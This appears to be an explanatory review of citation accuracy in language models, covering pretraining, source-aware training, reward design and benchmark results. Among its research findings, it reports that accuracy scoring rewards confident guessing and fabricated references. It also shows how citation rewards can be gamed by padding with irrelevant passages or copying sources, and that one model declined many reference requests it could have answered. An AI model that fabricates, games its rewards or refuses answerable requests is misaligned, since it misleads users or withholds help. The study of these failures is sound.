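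Partial support is a particular concern when comparing model sizes. If a larger model combines more facts in each sentence, its sources will more often support only part of a sentence, and judgements are least reliable in those cases. Buchmann and Gurevych avoided automatic judges in their main test, citing earlier work in which the accuracy of such judges fell to about 50% in complex cases.

Errors that affect all models equally make differences look smaller. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good citations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 50% of a small model's citations are good and 70% of a larger model's are, the measured rates will be 50% and 66%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 16 points. Errors that differ between models are worse, because they can create a gap or reverse one.

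Wang and colleagues checked their judge, a Qwen3 model, against their own labels for 200 statements. The citation F1 was the same for 81.0% of them, with similar results for short, medium and long passages. They also had a Llama model rescore 35,926 statements from the smallest and largest models in the study. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.88 and differed by only 0.006 on average. However, that average combines the smallest and largest models, so it could hide a judge that scores one too high and the other too low.

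## Why pre-training can store a fact without its source

Measurement explains only part of the gap between answers and citations. A model can also learn a fact during pre-training without learning which documents state it, because ordinary text repeats facts far more often than it names their sources.

Thousands of textbooks, recipes and hiking guides state in different words that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and hardly any of them name a source. Knowing this fact helps a model predict text thousands of times during pre-training. Knowing that a particular physics textbook states it helps only where the text mentions both the fact and the textbook, which may happen once or never. Since stored facts interfere with one another, the model is likely to retain the fact but lose its connection to the textbook.

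The order of the text matters too. A web page usually has its title at the top, so a model practises predicting the text from the title. Citing requires the opposite, predicting the title from a single fact. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

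Experiments support two parts of this explanation: models can learn the facts in a set of documents while failing to name the documents, and training them on the links between facts and documents improves their citations. The claim that the same mechanism causes poor citing in commercial models is still an inference. To test it, researchers would have to count how often those models' training text links facts to sources, and developers rarely publish that text.

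### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that some models must invent facts of a kind that tends to appear only once in training. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose a model trains on a million posts about lunches, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. By a classical statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, about half of all future posts will then report a lunch that is missing from the training text. Kalai and Vempala consider a calibrated model, in which the statements generated with a given probability are, on average, that common in real text. Such a model has to give about half its probability to lunches it has never seen. False lunches vastly outnumber true ones and nothing distinguishes them, so nearly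 all of that half goes to inventions. In general:

share of invented facts ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − two small terms

The share seen once is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents. Miscalibration is how far the model is from calibrated. One of the small terms depends on the ratio of true to false statements. The other shrinks as the training set grows, and is about 0.007 with a million documents if the bound is to hold with 99% probability.

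Kalai and Vempala do not think this explains fabricated references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so few references appear only once. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model's parameters have to store much more than article titles. They also suggest that changing pre-training alone might correct the problem.

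Kalai and Vempala's argument is about whether a reference exists, though, not whether it supports a claim. A paper's title may appear fifty times in the training text while only one passage attributes a particular result to the paper. If we treat each pairing of a claim with a paper as a fact to be learned, many pairings will appear once or not at all, and the bound could apply to them. Kalai and Vempala do not make this extension, and it fits their assumptions imperfectly. They assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but a title is often a clue to what the paper supports, so a model can sometimes match a claim to a paper without having seen them together.

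Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, challenge the same assumption because it leaves a model almost no chance of producing a true statement absent from its training text. They assume instead that some unseen statements are more plausible than others. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models made more correct discoveries when more of their training facts appeared only once. Removing rare facts to prevent made-up statements could therefore also reduce correct discoveries.

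*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument to questions, with a bound based on the share of prompts that appear only once in training with an answer other than "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) identifies the weakest condition under which the original framework implies hallucination, which researchers can measure directly.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested a very simple model that learns which words follow each other in lists of film facts. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could cut false statements by up to 40%, because the model then favours facts it has learned well. The improvement was significant in six of eight setups. These experiments did not involve citations, but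 they show that the frequency of facts in training can change how often a model makes false statements even when its size stays the same.

### Teaching a small model where its facts came from

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to name the training document an answer came from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four of these people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier was made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

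The researchers continued pre-training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents. In different runs, they put the identifier at the start of the document, at the end or after every sentence. They trained the model to answer questions about half of the documents and add the identifier, then tested it on the other half, whose identifiers had appeared only in pre-training. They restricted its citations to existing identifiers.

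When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers. When the identifier appeared only at the end of each document, the model still answered most questions correctly but cited poorly. The researchers think it had learned to produce the identifier after a whole document, but the test asked for it after a single fact. When they trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, its citations improved considerably. This suggests the model had stored the link between the fact and its source but could retrieve it only through the surrounding text.

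Another experiment comes close to testing this mechanism directly. When the researchers copied facts into several other documents, the model's answers improved but its citations did not. Its citations improved only when they trained it on several versions of each document, with the sentences reordered and the identifier unchanged. The model learned the link between a fact and its source by seeing them together repeatedly. But copying facts into other documents also gave each fact several true sources, so the citations may have failed to improve partly because the model had more documents to choose between.

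Using random eight-digit numbers instead of surnames as identifiers raised correct answers to 95.9% but lowered correct citations to 39.8%.

Putting the identifier after every sentence increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Reciting the document avoided much of this damage but made every answer longer. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that developers could limit these problems by adding identifiers only to sources they consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. The study used one model size and very uniform sentences, so it shows that such training can work but not how model size affects the results.

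### Training the link in both directions

*Cite Pretrain* moved the experiment to real documents and several model sizes. It continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 and Llama models on about 390 million tokens (fragments of text) from Wikipedia, other web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a collection of invented documents that the models could not have seen before. Each document was identified by its title, and the models could cite only these titles.

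The simpler method, passive indexing, adds the title at the end of each stretch of text. Active indexing also trains the models on questions and answers that another language model has written, in two directions:

- **From source to fact:** the question names a document and asks about something in it.
- **From fact to source:** the question draws on related passages from several documents, and the answer cites their titles.

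Both groups of models then learned from examples how to add citations to their answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, citation precision on RepliQA was 2.4% with passive indexing. It rose to 12.6% with source-to-fact practice, 21.6% with fact-to-source practice and 24.4% with both. The largest gain was on the scientific papers, from 2.4% to 32.6%. Adding the title after every fact, which had worked on the invented biographies, led to citation precision of only 2.5% on RepliQA, probably because the wording of facts varies more in real documents.

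The comparison across sizes bears directly on whether larger models answer better without citing better. These are the RepliQA results for Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Correct answers, passive | Citation precision, passive | Correct answers, active | Citation precision, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 22.8% | 1.8% | 24.5% | 10.5% |
| 7 billion | 24.8% | 2.4% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| 14 billion | 28.4% | 2.0% | 37.0% | 30.8% |

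With passive indexing, the larger models answered better but cited no better. The test had 1,000 questions, so the small differences in precision could easily be chance. With active indexing, citation precision nearly tripled from the smallest model to the largest and rose by more percentage points than the share of correct answers. The Llama models followed the same pattern. From 3 to 8 billion parameters, precision hardly changed with passive indexing (1.8% to 1.9%) but rose from 13.9% to 36.2% with active indexing.

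On Wikipedia questions, by contrast, the Qwen models' citation precision rose with size even with passive indexing, from 17.1% to 24.1% to 27.1%. Ordinary pre-training had already exposed the models to Wikipedia titles, which are often the name of the thing the question is about. The flat result therefore applies best to documents whose titles a model has rarely seen and cannot easily guess.

More repetition did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and only the RepliQA documents, the researchers varied how much text the model was given and measured how often its first choice of title was right.

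| Training | Whole document | Part of the document | Question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 27.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Passive, with more repetition | 74.6% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Active | 95.2% | 72.8% | 54.2% |

Repetition made the model much better at naming a document from its full text but no better at naming the source of an answer. Rewording the facts helped, but less than active indexing. With active indexing, citations were still improving when the practice material reached 16 times the length of the original documents.

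The model did more than guess likely titles. Its citation precision was 55.9% when the correct title closely resembled the question and answer, and still 40.0% when many other titles resembled them more than the correct one did. But the practice questions covered the same documents as the test questions and had a similar form, so some of the gain may come from practicing the task.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 without this training. On Wikipedia questions, its answers contained 52.7% of the expected points, compared with 27.6% for the actively trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its citation precision was lower, at 23.0% compared with 30.9%, but GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage because it could write any title, while the Qwen model had to choose from the collection. GPT-4.1 scored zero for citations on web pages, but a language model had made up some of those titles for the test,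 so GPT-4.1 could not have known them.

### Galactica, a family trained on marked citations

Meta AI included citations in the pre-training of Galactica, a family of five scientific models (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). The team trained the models on 106 billion tokens, mostly from 48 million scientific papers and abstracts. They put special markers around every citation and replaced numbers such as "[12]" with the cited paper's title and an author's surname. Each claim therefore appeared just before its source, which is the order that citing requires.

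In two tests, the models had to name the paper that introduced a concept, such as a type of neural network. In a third, they had to predict which work was cited at a given point in a paper they had not seen. The table compares the results of these tests with how often the models could write out an equation from its name.

| Parameters | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | References in papers | Equations |
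|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% | 41.7% |
| 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% | 51.5% |
| 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% | 68.2% |

Citing improved with every increase in size, but the last step, from 30 to 120 billion parameters, added only 3 to 7 percentage points for citations, compared with 17 for equations. Smaller models also tended to cite popular papers too often, a bias that shrank with size but did not disappear. All five models had the same training text and markers, which makes this one of the cleaner size comparisons available. But Taylor and colleagues did not train a version without the markers, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the markers and how much from a corpus full of scientific papers.

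The researchers counted how often each paper was cited in the training text. A model with 6.7 billion parameters named the right paper for 13.8% of machine-learning methods when the text cited that paper once, 43.0% when it cited it 10 to 24 times, and 78.6% when it cited it at least 500 times. The share of invented papers fell from 54.5% to zero. The model was wrong more than half the time even with 10 to 24 citations, which fits Kalai and Vempala's view that fabricated references have some cause other than a paper appearing only once. The gains from model size are consistent with limited capacity being a cause.

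Taylor and colleagues also trained a model that identified papers by codes instead of titles. For papers cited once, it invented only 3.5% of its references, but 1.8% were correct and the rest were to real papers that were not the right ones.

Meta AI had paused Galactica's public demo by the end of November 2022, about two weeks after the announcement, according to Weights & Biases' *Galactica*. An article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reported complaints that the model produced hate speech. It also criticised the model for recommending citations by mimicking existing citation patterns. Meta AI released the models for download, and the model card, *galactica 120b*, lists citation prediction among their intended uses.

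### Whether training or size sets the limit

On the invented documents in *Cite Pretrain*, training mattered more than size. The actively trained 3-billion-parameter model had a citation precision of 10.5%, about five times that of the passively trained 14-billion-parameter model. But size still made a large difference among models that had learned which sources their facts came from. A larger model therefore cites better from memory if its training text connects facts to sources often enough for it to learn the connection.

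Ordinary pre-training seems to do this for well-known works, which papers cite often. That would help explain why references improved with size in the four families that Smith and colleagues tested. But those models did not have to give the source of a particular claim, and the link between a claim and its source is the one that ordinary text is least likely to repeat.

It is unclear how far the results from special training would carry over to current models. The largest model in *Cite Pretrain* had 14 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Active indexing also added about seven tokens of practice for every token of the original documents. At that ratio, the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 would require about 14 trillion more. Developers could limit this practice to selected sources, but the models would then learn to cite only those.

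Citation accuracy might also fall as the number of documents grows. With active indexing, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a citation precision of 46.7% when trained on the RepliQA documents alone, but 24.4% when trained on the whole collection. The two runs may also have differed in how much the model trained on each document, so collection size may not be the only reason. A web-scale collection would contain far more documents, many of them near-copies or without a stable title.

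Both training studies also started from models that had already finished ordinary pre-training. A stronger test would train several sizes of one model from scratch, on text with and without links to sources, and count how often each link appears in the text. If the larger models cited better only when the text contained links, the lack of links would be what limits citation accuracy. If they also cited better without the links, size could partly make up for their absence.

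## How post-training affects citing, guessing and declining

Two models can store the same facts and still cite differently, because post-training affects how a model uses those facts. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each request, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can depend on whether the answer is right, whether its citations have the required form, whether the sources support it, or whether the model declined when it should have. Developers can change these criteria without adding parameters to the model.

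### Why scoring may reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and two colleagues at OpenAI with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that declines has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure. Developers compare their models on these tests, so they have an incentive to build models that guess.

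Penalizing wrong answers can make declining the better choice. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining scores zero. A model with probability p of being right averages p − k(1 − p) points by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is zero without a penalty and 50% with a penalty of one point. A model with a 20% chance of recalling the right paper should therefore name one if there is no penalty and decline if the penalty is one point.

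OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this with two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows follow from the published figures.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
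| Points per 100 questions, minus one per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly better on the usual measure. But it gave almost three times as many wrong answers, and subtracting one point for each wrong answer reverses the ranking.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that post-training aims to correct the hallucinations that pre-training encourages, but that the main accuracy scores work against this.

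The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows that OpenAI may have found the answer but objects that none of this is new. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that others had already proposed penalties for wrong answers. Their new claim is that a few tests with such penalties will achieve little while hundreds of others reward guessing.

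The lack of direct evidence is a bigger weakness. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy for a model trained to maximise accuracy, but not how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from such training. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without the penalty.

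### Larger models know more but do not always guess less

The OpenAI summary also suggests that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. If asked a question in Māori, a model that has learned no Māori can decline, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether that is enough to answer. If so, a larger model could answer more questions correctly without guessing less often.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured knowledge and guessing separately. They asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, without search tools, and told the models that it was better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

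The accuracy score is the share of all questions answered correctly, which is the same as coverage. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The overall score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Among open models, accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Some small models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano with 9 billion parameters, scored better overall than models of similar or larger size. These comparisons mix families, so the models differ in training as well as size.

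Anthropic's models come closer to a comparison within one family, although their sizes are unpublished. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 48% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, an older model from a larger tier. The rate for Haiku 4.5, from the smallest tier, was 26%. The table compares two of these models with the two that had the highest accuracy. Its last two columns are calculated from the others, and the final one leaves out partly correct answers.

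| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so a low rate does not make each answer more trustworthy. The overall score also has a weakness, because a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues point this out and add that no model came close to declining every question.

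How often a model guesses can also change sharply between two versions with similar knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, while accuracy stayed at about 53%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). The newer model therefore gave about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 41 for the older one. A change in post-training is the most likely explanation, but *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes that Google has not disclosed the newer model's size or training methods.

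Between November 2025 and that release in February 2026, Artificial Analysis also added AA-Omniscience to the ten tests in its main ranking. Kalai and colleagues recommend this kind of change, though the timing does not show that it influenced Google.

More recent results show low hallucination rates in both very small and very advanced models. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the revised questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%.

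The most accurate model on the revised set, Claude Fable 5.1, still guessed often. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, but its overall score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 overall with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly.

### Declining to give a reference

A model that is cautious about facts may not be cautious about references. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, 26 models had to supply a missing reference from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests and Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, both explaining that they could not supply reliable details. The other 24 models each declined fewer than 3%, and most of them never declined.

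The table compares these two with Sonnet 4.5, which fabricated the least among the models that rarely declined. Some of the figures were calculated from the published ones by subtraction or division.

| Share of responses | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 14.9% | 2.6% | 52.1% |
| Named a real paper | 52.5% | 84.4% | 37.7% |
| Fabricated | 32.6% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
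| Fabricated, out of requests answered | 38.3% | 13.3% | 21.3% |

Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models across all responses. But when it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, more often than Sonnet 4.5. Per 100 requests, it gave about three fewer fabricated references than Sonnet 4.5 and about 47 fewer references to real papers.

Opus 4.8 seems to have declined many requests that it could have answered with a real paper, not just those for which it would have invented one. The earlier Opus 4.6 gave a verifiable reference in 77.6% of its responses. If Opus 4.8 could recall as much, the requests it declined but could have answered well made up about 40% of the total. It may have recalled less, though, and Topaz and colleagues did not test every model on the same mix of passages. Declining was also often the right response, because most of the missing references were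 fabrications and there may have been no suitable paper to name.

Size doesn't explain which models declined. The two that declined are from the smallest and largest of these three tiers, and the middle one almost never did.

Haiku 4.5's results suggest that the wording of a request also matters. The model had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience but the highest fabrication rate in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. When testing citations from memory, Naser told the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed, so a model that knew only five could not follow both instructions. In the AA-Omniscience test, models could admit ignorance without breaking any instruction.

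### What the user asks for

Naser also varied the request while keeping the topics the same. When he asked for recent advances, defined as work from 2020 to 2025, the models fabricated 74.1% of their references. When he asked for the most important and influential papers, the rate was 55.0%. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 percentage points (GPT-5 mini) to 24 points (Llama 4 Scout).

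Recent papers probably appear less often in the training text, and some may have been published after the developer collected it. The fabrication rate also varied by field. Across all requests with citations, it was 26.6% for AI, which has many freely available papers, and 50.1% for structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls.

The average gap between recent and influential papers is 19 points, larger than the 16-point gap between Llama 4 Scout and the larger Maverick in the same audit. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the size comparison includes citations that the models chose from supplied lists. Still, a user who switches to a larger model and also asks for newer papers could easily see no improvement.

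In a third condition, Naser asked for explanations of the topics and told the models not to cite papers or authors. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. He concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but the result shows only that the models can follow an instruction not to cite. It doesn't show how often they would cite if the prompt didn't mention references.

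Post-training may also affect how many references a model gives. The two GPT-5 models in the audit gave the fewest citations and had the lowest fabrication rates. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident. Copying from the supplied lists could also explain this pattern.

### Reasoning at length

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning. Reasoning first tends to improve answers, but in some models it makes citations less complete.

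The clearest example is MiMo-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues tested on long documents, images and video. They compared a version with only supervised fine-tuning to one with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and ran each with reasoning off and on. The table shows results for the version with reinforcement learning. The first number in each cell is without reasoning and the second is with it.

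| Questions | Answer correctness | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long document | 55.3, 61.6 | 55.7, 55.2 | 46.0, 33.1 | 48.7, 39.2 |
| Several slides or articles | 61.6, 67.8 | 56.4, 59.4 | 52.8, 44.6 | 52.8, 48.6 |
| Search for one image or snippet | 55.2, 56.0 | 45.3, 56.8 | 41.0, 39.7 | 41.6, 44.3 |
| Video | 72.3, 73.4 | 56.1, 49.3 | 44.8, 22.3 | 47.6, 28.6 |

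With reasoning on, answers improved but citation recall fell in all four groups. On video questions, recall halved while answers barely changed. Zhou and colleagues' figures show precision falling on single documents and video, although they write that reasoning consistently raised this model's precision. They interpret the drop in recall as more conservative citing. The model may also use several pages while reasoning and then mention only the last one or two in its answer, though their scores cannot confirm this.

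Reinforcement learning changed this model's citations much less than switching reasoning on did. With reasoning off, citation F1 averaged 48.9 across the four groups before reinforcement learning and 47.7 after it. Switching reasoning on in the later version lowered the average to 40.2. Since it is the same model with the same parameters, neither size nor stored knowledge can explain that drop.

Reasoning can also improve citations. In GLM-4.6V, another model in the same test, switching it on improved answers, citation precision and citation recall in all four groups. On single documents, for example, answer correctness rose from 64.5 to 70.9 and citation F1 from 54.0 to 59.0. Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast with MiMo-VL to training, which is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways too.

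Reinforcement learning can also help a model recall facts without a long chain of reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found such gains in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Training on one set of questions also improved answers on others, which suggests that it made stored facts easier to retrieve and did not just teach the models particular answers. This fits the earlier finding that strong models fail to recall many facts they have stored. But the training covered only facts, and a model that gets better at recalling a fact may still be unable to name a paper that states it. This kind of training could therefore improve answers without improving citations.

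### Rewarding good citations

Developers can also include citations in the reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) does this for a model that searches for material and writes long, sourced answers. The reward for citations works as follows:

1. The method divides the answer into claims and notes which retrieved passages each claim cites.
2. It calculates what share of the cited passage numbers belong to passages that the search really returned. If the answer cites nothing, this score is zero.
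3. A language model acting as judge reads each claim beside the combined text of the passages it cites. Full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one.
4. The judge also decides whether the combined text is relevant to the claim, which earns 1 or 0.
5. The method treats the support score as recall and the relevance score as precision, combines them into an F1 score, and adds the score from step 2 with fixed weights.

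Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If the cited text is relevant to a claim but only partly supports it, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Because the judge rates the passages together, a model can add an irrelevant passage to a relevant one without necessarily losing precision under this reward. Liu, Zhang and Liang's measure would count the extra citation as an error.

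*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, with 60% of the weight on F1 and 40% on the form of the citations. Citations in perfect form that support nothing would still earn 0.4 out of 1. The judge's instructions are also lenient, since a claim counts as fully supported if the passage supports most of it, and as partly supported even if a small part contradicts the passage. The instructions also describe a fully supported claim as almost identical to the passage, which could encourage a model to copy its sources. Gao and colleagues showed with the top search result that copying produces excellent citation scores even when the answer is poor, so developers need to reward the quality of the answer as well.

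*MCite-RL* (2026) offers evidence that citation rewards work. It compared two training runs for a system that retrieves images and other material, one with a reward for citations and one without. Without the reward, citation precision rose slightly but soon levelled off, especially on kinds of questions not used in training. With the reward, performance improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of questions. The run without the reward resembles the pattern some researchers see when they compare model sizes, in which answering improves but citing improves only a little.

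The run with citation rewards also made the model's output more predictable, which *MCite-RL* takes as a sign of more confident and robust writing. Predictability alone is weak evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake consistently.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) used a simpler reward that requires no judge. It trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to find the paper cited at a given point in a published article. The model searches, inspects the results and selects one paper. It makes eight attempts at each passage and is rewarded only for those in which it selects the paper that the article's author cited.

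Training then compares the attempts with one another. If two of the eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so training strengthens the searches and choices that led to those two and weakens those that led to the other six. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt earns the average reward and the model learns nothing from the passage.

The model can choose only from papers its search returned, so it cannot invent one. However, the reward gives full credit for matching the author's citation, even if the author cited the wrong paper, and no credit for a different paper that supports the statement equally well.

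These rewards could reduce the differences between model sizes or increase them. A small model might learn to cite every passage it uses, since this depends more on habit than on memory. But in *Cite Pretrain*, training models to cite from memory improved citations more in larger models, so the result may not carry over to models that search. A direct test would give every size in one family the same citation reward and compare the gains, much as *Beyond Reasoning* did for facts.

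## What a reader can infer from a source that a model gives

Many people now see a model's citations in answers that draw on a web search. Some of the cited links lead nowhere, though nearly all should work, because a model of any size can copy them from its search results. A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim.

### Links from web search

A dead link may have worked once, or the model may have invented it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to tell the two apart. The researchers tested 23,269 links from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Eight systems were ordinary models with search, and two were research agents, which search many times and write a long report. When a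 link returned an error or failed to connect, the researchers looked for a saved copy of the page, and counted the link as outdated if they found one and as invented if they did not.

| System | Links tested | Dead | Invented | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
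| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The rates of invention that Rao and colleagues report could be too high, although the researchers call them lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved counts as invented.

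The table has three pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same developer: GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The larger model did not invent clearly fewer links in any pair. The widest gap is between the GPT-4.1 models, where the smaller model invented about 22 links and the larger 18, a difference that could easily be chance. By contrast, when Topaz and colleagues had models cite from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave verifiable references far more often than Flash and GPT-4o mini. Search therefore seems to remove most of larger models' advantage in naming real sources, although the GPT samples are too small to rule out a modest difference.

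The way a system searches made a larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links as an ordinary search model and 13.3% as a research agent. The agent gave about 113 links per report, so a typical report had about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, so research agents do not always do worse. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Gemini's may blend the addresses of several pages, but they could not inspect either system. The four ordinary OpenAI models gave about 110 dead links in total, none of which had a saved copy. This suggests that these models sometimes composed an address instead of copying it from their search results.

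The share of dead links also varies with the subject of the question. In a second test, with questions written by experts in 32 fields, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

An earlier test, reported in March 2025 in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, produced much worse results. Testers gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They had picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search showed the source in its first three results, yet the tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong. In response to 200 prompts, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

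The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined to answer less often. Similarly, on AA-Omniscience, more knowledgeable models did not always guess less. However, a paid tool is not necessarily a larger model, and finding an article is a different task from answering a question. The lower rates of invented links in later tests therefore do not directly measure progress.

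### When the link and the claim do not match

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied newer systems in everyday use. 613 people donated their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and the researchers also gave 1,000 of the users' prompts to one model from each company. Only 1–2% of the cited links were invented.

The models differed widely in how often they searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts, Grok 4.3 on 766, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 584 and GPT-5.3 on only 140. The developer's instructions explain some of this difference. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. A model that hasn't searched gives references from memory, where fabrication is far more common, so it helps a reader to find out first whether the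 model searched.

Searching usually improved the answers, but not always. A judge model rated factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3 chose to search, it scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it. Claude scored slightly lower with search, at 3.29 compared with 3.41.

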